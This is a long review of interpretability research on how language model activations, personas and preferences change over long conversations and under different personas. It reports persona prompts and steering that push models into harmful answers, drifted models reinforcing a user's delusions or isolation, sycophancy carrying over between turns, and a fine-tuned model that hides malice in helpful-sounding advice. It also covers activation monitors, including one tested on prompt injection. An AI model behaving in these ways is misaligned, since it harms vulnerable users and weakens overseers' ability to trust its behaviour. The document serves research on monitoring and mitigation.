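They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. They took the activations at, say, the 200th token of many different texts, scaled each to length 1, and computed

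d = 1 / average of (x · x′)²

where x and x′ are activations from two different texts. If the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average squared product is 1/k and d equals k. The estimate rose steadily with position. When the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, it stayed nearly flat.

They then compared each token's activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. If the activations were stationary, meaning that their statistics didn't depend on position, the similarity at a given distance would be the same throughout the text. In both models it varied with position, so the activations are non-stationary.

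Finally, they measured how much of a token's activation they could rebuild from the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, those earlier activations accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance. Some of this is expected from geometry alone, because 500 random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 2B would capture about 22 percent of a random vector's variance. The rest reflects structure that a token's activation shares with its context.

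These results suggest how a probe fitted on short texts could fail on long ones. Training barely constrains the probe's weights along directions that short texts rarely use, so activity along those directions in a long text could raise or lower the score. But Lubana and colleagues did not test probes, and non-stationary activations don't necessarily change a particular reading. For example, the margin between two answers stays the same if both shift equally.

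### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about time

Researchers who track features through a conversation often rely on a sparse autoencoder. It turns each activation xₜ into a code zₜ, a long list of feature values that are nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation as Dzₜ, where the columns of D are the directions of the features. Training minimises a cost of the form

C = Σₜ ( |xₜ − Dzₜ|² + λR(zₜ) )

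The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is a penalty for using features, such as the number of active ones, weighted by λ. Lubana and colleagues showed that this loss function contains an assumption about time. A simplified version of their argument follows.

1. Minimising C is the same as maximising exp(−C), which one can treat as the probability of the codes given the activations, up to a constant.
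2. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the probability of the activations given the codes, multiplied by the prior probability of the codes. The error term supplies the first factor and the penalty supplies the prior.
3. The penalty is a sum with one term per token, and the exponential of a sum is a product. The prior is therefore

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

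4. A joint probability that splits into a separate factor for each token is the definition of independence. The factors also have the same form at every position, so the prior expects the same number of active features at the end of a text as at the beginning.

For example, if the penalty counts active features, one "cooking" feature that stays active for 50 tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 unrelated features that are each active for one token. The penalty doesn't favour the first description, even though that description is usually better for a recipe.

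An assumption in the training cost doesn't force the result to conform to it, because the activations themselves are correlated over time. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far ordinary features persist in Pythia 160M, a small research model, and Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they measured how strongly the activations point along its direction, and computed the share of the increase that remains τ tokens after the feature fires:

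R(τ) = (level after τ tokens − usual level) / (level on firing − usual level)

If the usual level is 2, the level when the feature fires is 10 and the level 50 tokens later is 4, then R(50) is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences assembled from sentences of different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the document's continuity. Feature values from earlier tokens also helped reconstruct later activations. A standard autoencoder doesn't use this information because it encodes each token separately.

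### When the sparsity budget is too small

Many autoencoders limit the number of active features; a TopK autoencoder, for example, allows exactly K per token. Lubana and colleagues proved that if the activations near some point can vary in more than K independent ways, an autoencoder with a low error must use different sets of features for neighbouring activations. Any fixed set of K features can rebuild only a K-dimensional region, which has too few dimensions to cover the neighbourhood.

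In the simplest case, the activations lie on a quarter circle of radius 1 and K is 1. With features at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, an activation at 22 degrees is closest to the first feature and one at 23 degrees is closest to the second, so moving one degree turns one feature off and another on. Near that boundary, the autoencoder also loses about 14 percent of the activation's squared length. A feature every 10 degrees would reduce the loss to under 1 percent but split one smooth curve among ten features. If K were 2, the features at 0 and 90 degrees would reconstruct every point exactly, and their values would change gradually along the curve.

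An autoencoder feature that is active early in a conversation and inactive later is ambiguous evidence of instability. The model may have stopped representing the concept, or the activation may have crossed a boundary between two features. Probing the same activations, or measuring how far they still point along the feature's direction, helps distinguish these cases.

The claim that long texts exceed the usual budgets is less certain than the proof. The dimension estimate describes how activations at the same position vary across texts, while the budget limits the number of features in each activation. If every text activated exactly one of k perpendicular features, the estimate would be k, but a budget of one feature per token would be enough. The estimate can therefore grow even if later tokens each need no more features than earlier ones. BatchTopK autoencoders, a common variant, also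 fix only the average number of active features over a batch, so they can use more features on some tokens than on others.

### Separating the predictable from the new

To replace the independence assumption, Lubana and colleagues proposed Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer computes the predictable part as a weighted mixture of codes from earlier tokens. A standard sparse autoencoder then encodes the remaining, novel part, and the sparsity limit applies only to that part. "Predictable" is a slightly loose term, because the current token's activation helps set the weights of the mixture.

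The method rebuilt activations about as accurately as standard autoencoders. The predictable part supplied 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance, while the novel part explained about 65 percent. The researchers take this to mean that the predictable part captures a large, slowly changing component and the novel part captures most of the changes from token to token. Similarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, support this. The predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow component of the activations and 0.18 against the fast one, while standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow component and 0.54 against the fast one.

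The two parts also behaved differently on structured text. In 50 short stories with clearly marked events, tokens had similar predictable codes only when they came from the same event. Their novel codes, and their codes from standard autoencoders, showed little similarity even within the same event. In the openings of 1,000 chatbot conversations, only the predictable codes cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's. This test used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, so it does not show that the separation lasts beyond that point.

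Evidence from ambiguous sentences is harder to interpret. In "The old man the boat", "man" first looks like a noun but turns out to be a verb. The researchers compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, and the similarities between the predictable codes of the subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both. They conclude that the predictable part captures the structure needed for the correct reading, but a code that did not reflect the ambiguity could produce the same result.

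One experiment tested whether the model uses the information in the predictable codes. The researchers repeated the task in which a model reads a random walk over words on a hidden grid, using nine words and Gemma 2 2B. The predictable codes reproduced the grid clearly. When the researchers replaced the last token's predictable code with that of another word, the model's predictions changed to that word's neighbours for four of the nine words. Editing the novel part also worked for two of those four. The predictable part therefore has some influence on the model's output, but the experiment showed this for fewer than half the words on a small grid.

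The method still assumes that the novel parts are independent over time. Training was sometimes unstable on Llama until the researchers changed the sparsity rule, and in a deeper layer of Llama the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. They left systematic tests of whether the codes affect behaviour to later work. They also did not examine judgements of truth, preferences or personas, so it is still unknown whether a frozen probe would transfer better from short texts to long ones if it were applied to the predictable part.

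### Training features to persist

Another approach keeps the standard autoencoder and rewards continuity during training. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserved 20 percent of the features for high-level content, such as the topic, and assumed that this content stays roughly constant within a text. They added a cost that, in simplified form, is

L = −log [ exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + Σ exp(sⱼ)) ]

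Here s₀ is the similarity between a token's high-level features and those of the token before it, and each sⱼ is the similarity to a token from a different text. With three other texts, a similarity of 0.9 within the text and 0.1 to each of the others gives a loss of 0.85. If all four similarities are 0.9, the loss is 1.39. Features that never change therefore have a higher loss than features that are steady within a text but differ between texts.

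On Gemma 2 2B, the resulting autoencoder explained 75 percent of the variance, about the same as standard ones. Its high-level features changed less abruptly from token to token, but its low-level features changed more abruptly, so its features as a whole were no smoother. Probes on its features were better than probes on standard features at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and they identified parts of speech nearly as well. Steering with the high-level features gave a better balance between adding the intended concept and keeping the text coherent.

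In one demonstration, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Different features became active in each passage, but some kept firing in later, unrelated passages. The researchers suggest that the model retains information from the earlier text. The autoencoder's design supports this, because it encodes each token separately, so whatever keeps a feature active must be present in the current activation. The demonstration doesn't show whether the model uses this leftover information.

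Der and colleagues question the assumption that high-level content stays constant, noting that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions rather than smoothly. The assumption also conflicts with the Gemma script in which truth readings flipped as the model switched roles. The added loss term compares neighbouring tokens, so it would hardly penalise one change per turn, but the features might still not register the change. Bhalla and colleagues mention tracking changes in a model's behaviour only as future work. Most of their evidence comes from Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and the autoencoder for the one larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, had completed only a fifth of its training.

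Luo and colleagues object that both methods decide in advance which features should carry lasting information. They also report that Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion parameters and, at an equal budget, rebuilds activations less accurately than their own method. Their persistent sparse autoencoder learns a separate rate of decay for each feature:

state now = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × new activity

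This λ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty weight above. The state decays by half after one token when λ is 0.5, and after about 69 tokens when λ is 0.99. Training gave most features fast decay and a few slow decay. The slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. In a case study on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, slow features kept the injection detectable over long contexts and influenced a monitor's verdict.

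This kind of memory is useful for monitoring, since an alarm should stay on after the sentence that triggered it has ended. But it makes stability harder to study, because the autoencoder stores the state outside the model. A slow feature's state can stay high after the model's own activations have lost the information. Finding out whether the model still carries that information requires measuring the activations directly, as Luo and colleagues did with R(τ).

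## Does the assistant's character stay in place over a long conversation?

A long text can also change which role a model is playing, as Lampinen and colleagues suspected when Gemma's truth readings swung back and forth. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the role more directly. They found the direction in activation space that separates the default assistant from other characters, then tracked three open-weight models along it during conversations of up to 15 turns.

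### A map of characters

The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Combining every instruction with every question gave 1,200 answers per role.

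A judge model then sorted the answers by whether they played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the successful answers, with separate averages for full and partial performances. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to identify the main differences between the roles. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions covered 70 percent of the variation. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant, recorded on the same questions without a role, was 3 percent of the range away from the professional end. On the other leading directions,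 it was somewhere in the middle.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly as a difference of two averages:

v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors for full role-play)

At the middle layer, this difference vector had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first principal component. The paper recommends using the difference vector because the first component doesn't mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

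A model's position on the axis is the projection h · v, and a high value means the model resembles the default assistant. A low value shows the model has moved away from the assistant but not which character it has moved towards. The axis also depends on the roles the researchers chose. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar direction and uses it only as a measuring scale, without treating it as the unique direction for the assistant.

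Position on the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be a human or some other entity. Pushing hard made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, poetic prose. Much of this structure seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. The role vectors in the base version of Gemma 2 27B were nearly identical to those in the chat version, and pushing base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants.

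### Where conversations lead

The drift experiment covered four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophy about AI. For each kind, the researchers wrote five user profiles and a language model generated 20 topics per profile, giving 100 conversations per kind. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The model under test had no system prompt, the block of instructions that developers usually put before a conversation. After each turn, the researchers averaged the model's activations over its reply and projected the result onto the axis.

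The models stayed near the default throughout coding conversations and most writing conversations. Gemma drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. All three models moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Llama moved furthest in philosophical discussions about AI.

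The researchers also grouped the user messages by meaning. Replies were furthest from the default when the user pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its existence felt like, requested a specific authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress. They were closest to it after well-defined tasks, editing requests, and technical or how-to questions.

### The latest message or accumulated wear?

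A downward trend over 15 turns could mean that a conversation gradually weakens the persona. One proposed mechanism is attention decay, in which the original instructions receive a shrinking share of the model's attention as text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds and suggested attention decay as the cause. But attention decay can't easily explain the results on the Assistant Axis. The models in those experiments had no system prompt whose influence could fade, so their default character must have come from training.

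Lu and colleagues tested how well a user's message predicts the position of the model's next reply. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, and fitted a regression from these vectors to the positions of the replies. The latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

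Each message predicts the model's position better than it predicts the model's movement, which suggests that each message largely sets the position afresh. If each message instead pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it already was, and the pushes added up, the message should predict the movement better.

The two results are compatible with a model that has no memory of its earlier position, even though the latest message explains as little as 10 percent of the variance in movement. Suppose the latest message explains 65 percent of the variance in such a model's position. If consecutive messages were unrelated, it would explain about 33 percent of the variance in movement, because movement depends equally on the previous message. But consecutive messages in a conversation are usually similar, and if the positions they predict have a correlation of about 0.56, the figure falls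 to 10 percent.

The regression results don't prove that the earlier conversation has no effect. A message about grief indicates that the conversation is therapy-like, and perhaps that it is well advanced, so the regression may attribute effects of the earlier conversation to the message. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message itself depends on the conversation. A cleaner test would place the same message after different conversations and compare the resulting positions.

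One case study suggests that drift is reversible. An opening prompt moved Qwen far from its default position, and it answered several harmful questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, and Qwen's position returned to the normal range. It refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. If drift accumulated with every turn, it should not have reversed as the conversation got longer.

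### From position to harmful answers

The researchers used two-turn conversations to test whether distance from the default makes harmful behaviour more likely. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question, which gave 2,750 openings. The researchers then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, in separate conversations. The rate of harmful answers in the second turn was higher when the model's position in the first turn was further from the assistant end, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 in magnitude.

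Squaring these correlations shows that position accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, but models far from it did not always give them. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The role instruction also stayed in the context during the second turn, so it could have influenced both the position and the answer. Interventions provide better evidence that position matters. Pushing the models towards the assistant end substantially reduced harmful answers to prompts designed to make them adopt a harmful persona.

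### Activation capping

Ordinary steering pushes every token by the same amount, even when the model is already behaving normally. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed activation capping, which acts only when the projection drops below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis at the given layer, scaled to length 1. If τ is 10 and the projection is 6, the minimum of −4 and 0 is −4, so the formula adds 4v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 13, the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. The method therefore sets a floor, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) makes this clearer by writing the new projection as max(p, τ) for a floor and min(p, τ) for a cap, where p is the old projection.

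To choose τ, the researchers compared four percentiles of the projections of 912,000 answers from the mapping stage. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the default assistant's average projection, so the floor probably also raises the projections of many ordinary replies slightly. Capping only one layer had no useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of each model.

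With these settings, the models gave nearly 60 percent fewer harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based prompts, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, so a 60 percent relative reduction would leave a success rate of about 26 to 35 percent. The researchers chose the settings using these same prompts and tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

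They then replayed conversations in which the models had drifted. Without capping, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had awakened an AI, and in other conversations Qwen and Llama reinforced the isolation of users in distress. With capping, Qwen answered the first user more cautiously, and both models encouraged distressed users to seek contact with other people. The replays kept the users' messages unchanged, so they don't show how a person would have responded to the new replies.

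The threshold may not be stable across contexts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. If the default assistant's projection in another language is below the English floor, capping will alter its normal replies, and if the projection is far above the floor, the assistant can drift a long way before capping has any effect.

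It is also unclear whether changing the activations is better than changing the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared activation steering methods with a prompting baseline on two models. No steering method had a stronger intended effect than the prompt without also causing more side effects.

### Does an earlier reply influence the next one?

The regression concerned the user's messages, but a model's own replies also remain in the context. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal, a sycophantic reply or a wrong answer makes another of the same kind more likely. They measured behaviour and activations in Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model and each of six datasets, they built 100 conversations of 20 turns, ordering the questions so that each resembled the one before.

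They treated the conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The two states were "behaviour present" and "behaviour absent". Carryover can then be expressed as

c = P(present | previously present) − P(present | previously absent)

which is 0 if the previous reply makes no difference. (The paper reports c + 1, the trace of the chain's transition matrix.) On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 33 percent of the time after an answer, so c was 57 percentage points.

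However, neighbouring questions resembled each other, so a model might refuse two in a row because both deserve refusal. Simhi and colleagues ran two relevant checks. They shuffled the questions and, in a separate test using only Llama, kept the question fixed and compared cases in which the previous reply had or hadn't shown the behaviour. The table gives c in percentage points, calculated from their transition probabilities.

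| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 14 | 6 | 13 |

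The researchers regard the fixed-question results as consistent with their main results, but the effect for refusal is much smaller. Most of the apparent carryover in refusals probably occurred because the questions were similar. More of the effect remained for sycophancy, so earlier replies do seem to influence it. The comparison is imperfect because the first two columns average three models, while the last uses one model and a smaller pool of questions. Shuffling also makes a conversation incoherent, which could weaken real carryover.

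Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations at the first token of replies that showed each behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and computed the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for wrong answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles were associated with more carryover (rank correlation 0.78). They call this a geometric trap, in which widely separated states are hard to leave. But shuffling the questions removed most of the carryover and barely changed the angles, so wide separation alone can't be enough to trap a model.

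The most recent reply had by far the strongest influence, and replies two and three turns back had less. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed similar patterns of carryover on the four datasets used to test them, but only their behaviour could be measured.

A small exploratory study of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, found a more abrupt change. The model violated an instruction in 21 of 26 dialogues, and in 20 of those the break was sudden, most often around turn 10. The study recorded activations only at every fifth turn and made no interventions. All 12 of its safety dialogues ended in a violation, so it had no successful ones for comparison. A sudden break doesn't rule out gradual accumulation, since the formula of Bigelow and colleagues allows for both.

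### When models talk to each other

An attractor is a state that a process moves towards from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in debates, most of them 20 turns long, between language models on 20 controversial topics. They measured only the text of the replies. Their "latent space" comes from a separate program that converts each reply into a vector, so it doesn't directly measure the activations of the debating models.

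When two copies of the same model debated, the replies of different models began in a shared region of this space, but each model's replies ended in their own region. For selected models, repeated runs of the same model ended in similar places. The models also separated when the copies had no assigned side.

The researchers' separation score is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies. For models A and B, with spreads W and centres μ, this equals

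S = 1 + ( W(B) + |μ(A) − μ(B)|² ) / W(A)

Ko and Geiping count any score above 1 as separation, but the formula gives more than 1 whenever the replies vary at all. Even two models with identical final replies would score 2. The plots and repeated runs are more informative than the score.

In debates between different models, the final replies were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each model debated itself. The models often influenced each other unequally. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have ended with its own copy and 1 means it moves as far as its partner's usual endpoint, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Partners of Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping cite a better-known example from a 2025 Anthropic report, the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In more than 90 percent of conversations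 between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbolic communication.

Attractors may look like evidence that history binds a model, but they can arise without any long memory. Suppose a reply's position x depends only on the message before it, and that this message comes from a copy that follows the same rule:

next x = 0.8x − 1

If the position starts at 0, it moves to −1 after one reply, about −3.4 after five and about −4.5 after ten, and it settles at −5. If it starts at −8, it rises to −5. The drift is gradual even though each reply depends only on the last message. A user who changes the subject breaks the loop, which is consistent with Qwen's return to its default after a few practical questions. A user who mirrors the model's tone keeps the loop going, and something like this could have happened in the philosophical conversations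 on the Assistant Axis.

### Long coding sessions

Coding agents now work in sessions much longer than 15 or 20 turns. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The longest had 2,484 user turns. At chosen points, the researchers copied the context, asked a model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the questions could not affect the session. Almost all their results concern only behaviour.

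A typical question was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. A typical assistant's reply, such as one that disclaims personal preferences, scored 3, and a plain personal commitment scored 0. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler text minus the score after the real session. To control for length, the filler had the same length and turn structure as the session.

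In one representative session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Of 22 models, 21 had no gap on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, so the sessions had not simply made the answers worse.

The same question thus received different answers after different histories, so the models were not responding only to the latest message. But the effect appeared early and did not build up over the session. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap across the 57 sessions was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 after a single step of the representative session. Text from an unrelated session changed the answers about as much as the real history did. Compaction, in which the software replaces earlier text with a summary, made almost no difference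 over 169 occurrences. The models appear to respond to being in a coding session of any kind.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.17 with the main judge, but across five judges it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, with a consensus of only 0.04. Differences between models were clearer. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had one of 0.01.

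These answers also may not show a change of character. A model that names Python as its favourite after hours of Python work may just be giving a suitable reply, and the preferences it states need not match the ones that guide its choices. Answers to questions about identity scored near the maximum after both real sessions and filler, so the models still presented themselves as AI assistants.

Briefly reminding Claude Sonnet 5 that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences raised its average score from 1.54 to 2.91, but this comes close to giving the model the answer that the judge rewards. Exchanges with the same structure about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16.

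In one experiment, Ding and colleagues connected these answers to activations. A coding session had lowered Qwen3-32B's position on the Assistant Axis, and they steered the model back along the axis at its middle layer. The position recovered as they steered more strongly, but the score for the model's answers fell by 0.24. They tested one layer and three steering strengths, and did not check whether steering had made the text less fluent, so the result doesn't show that the axis is irrelevant to this kind of drift. In this test, though, a monitor that read only the axis would have shown the assistant returning to its default while its answers moved further from it.

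## Are preferences and goals represented the same way under different personas and tasks?

The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but not what the new character prefers. A sadist and a helpful assistant would choose different tasks, and a model could represent their preferences separately or reuse the same representation for both. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They trained a probe on the assistant's preferences and applied it to other personas.

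### From choices to a preference vector

The researchers inferred preferences from choices instead of asking the models what they liked. They collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and a set of harmful requests. They then showed the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose one to complete. From the choices they fitted a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that task to others. In the Thurstonian model they used, a task's appeal varies randomly around its utility μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing task i over task j is

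P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and the utilities differ by 1, the model should choose the preferred task about 76 percent of the time.

Next, they showed the model each task by itself and recorded the activations at the marker that ends the user's message. They trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from these activations and call the probe's weights the preference vector. On Gemma, the predictions correlated at 0.867 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.834 when they left a whole topic out of training. The figures for Qwen were 0.943 and 0.872. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an online write-up of this work, reports that a Gemma probe also predicted with 77 percent accuracy which of two tasks the model would choose.

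The probe could have relied on the tasks' content, such as whether a request was harmful, instead of the model's preferences. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate program that converts text into vectors. The baseline did worse for both models, especially on unseen topics.

They also kept the tasks fixed and changed the preferences. When they added "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. In another test, they edited one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add or remove an interest. The task that matched the interest ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

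### A reading that should flip

To test a larger change in preferences, the researchers told the model to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics, supplied a reply that fulfilled each request, and read the frozen probe at the end of each reply. The table shows Gemma's average probe score for the harmful versions minus its average for the harmless ones.

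| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Unlike the flipped truth readings in the Gemma conversations, this flip is expected from a working probe, because the evil persona does prefer different tasks. If the readings stayed negative, the probe would be measuring harmfulness or the assistant's preferences, regardless of which persona the model was playing.

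The encoder's difference also shrank by about two thirds, so the text of the conversation explains part of the change but not the reversal. The encoder can reverse, since its scores for true and false statements swapped sides when the prompt told the model to lie.

The full reversal on harmful tasks occurred only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message in both models, and at the end of the reply in Qwen, the evil persona moved the difference towards zero but left it negative. At the end of the user's message, the text encoder also separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did, so it is a stronger baseline at that position.

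The probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, although it was trained without truth labels. On Gemma, it scored true statements about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, but under a persona described as a compulsive liar, it scored them 1.84 lower. The direction therefore seems to reflect what the current character favours more generally, not only which tasks it would choose.

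### Reading one persona with another's probe

To test transfer more broadly, Gilg and colleagues measured utilities for seven personas: the default assistant, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil persona, and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience. They picked the last six from a larger set for their dissimilar preferences, because a probe would transfer easily between personas with similar ones.

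Even so, most of the personas share some tastes, and a probe that predicted only the assistant's preferences would get some of the others' right. The researchers therefore compared the probe's accuracy with the correlation between the two personas' utilities. For the evil persona and the assistant, that correlation was −0.146. If the probe's predictions had reflected only the assistant's tastes, their correlation with the evil persona's utilities should have been around 0.867 × −0.146, or −0.13, but it was +0.243. The same kind of improvement appeared for all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona.

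The change of sign is good evidence that the two personas share something, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The probes were also strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Across the 30 combinations that exclude the assistant, their predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations they read. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

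Probes transferred less reliably to personas created by training than to those created by prompts. On 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to have different characters, a probe from the original model beat the baseline every time, though the researchers chose the best layer for each character. One version had learned to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice. Its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 122B into a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe at 0.05 with the assistant's. The two experiments differ in model, size and training method, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

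An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". The later version states only that some preference information transfers, which fits these results better.

### The same role in choice, with opposite scores

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of another at layer 23 while Gemma compared the two. Reversing the signs changed how often Gemma chose a given task from about 1 percent to 99 percent, though the added vector was only 6 percent as long as a typical activation. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Under the six persona prompts, the preference vector changed the rate from about 5 percent to 95 percent on average.

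The vector plays a similar role in choice under every persona tested, since adding it to a task makes the model more likely to choose that task. The score a particular task receives depends on the persona, however, so two personas can still make opposite choices. For example, a request for a threatening letter should score low under the assistant and high under the evil persona, but raising its score makes the model more likely to write the letter in both cases.

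The vector's effect on paired choices was constant across personas, but its other effects differed. When the researchers applied it to open-ended questions, a judge's rating of how evil the answers were rose from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil persona but stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, under the assistant. The vector also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 95 percent under the evil persona and to 45 percent under the assistant.

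Two results count against treating the vector as the place where a model stores its preferences. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering shifted Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately. And when the researchers removed the component along the vector from every token in Gemma, 98 to 99 percent of its choices stayed the same, whereas removing a random direction left 75 to 96 percent unchanged. Their simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many other directions, so the model can still choose without this one.

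In a patching experiment, the researchers ran the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end-of-message marker from one run to the other. Copying them at all layers flipped the choice in 57 percent of cases. Copying a single layer worked mainly between layers 25 and 34, whereas steering on the tasks' tokens worked between layers 17 and 26. This fits a process in which the model first evaluates each task at that task's tokens and then gathers the results at the marker.

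### Preference or obedience?

Gilg and colleagues argue that the vector does not just measure obedience to the persona prompt, mainly because steering can make a persona disobey. Harmful tasks could score higher under the evil prompt simply because choosing them complies with it. But if the vector increased obedience, steering would move the evil persona towards the harmful task whichever task it was applied to. Instead, the choice followed the steered task, and the evil persona chose harmless tasks when the researchers steered towards them.

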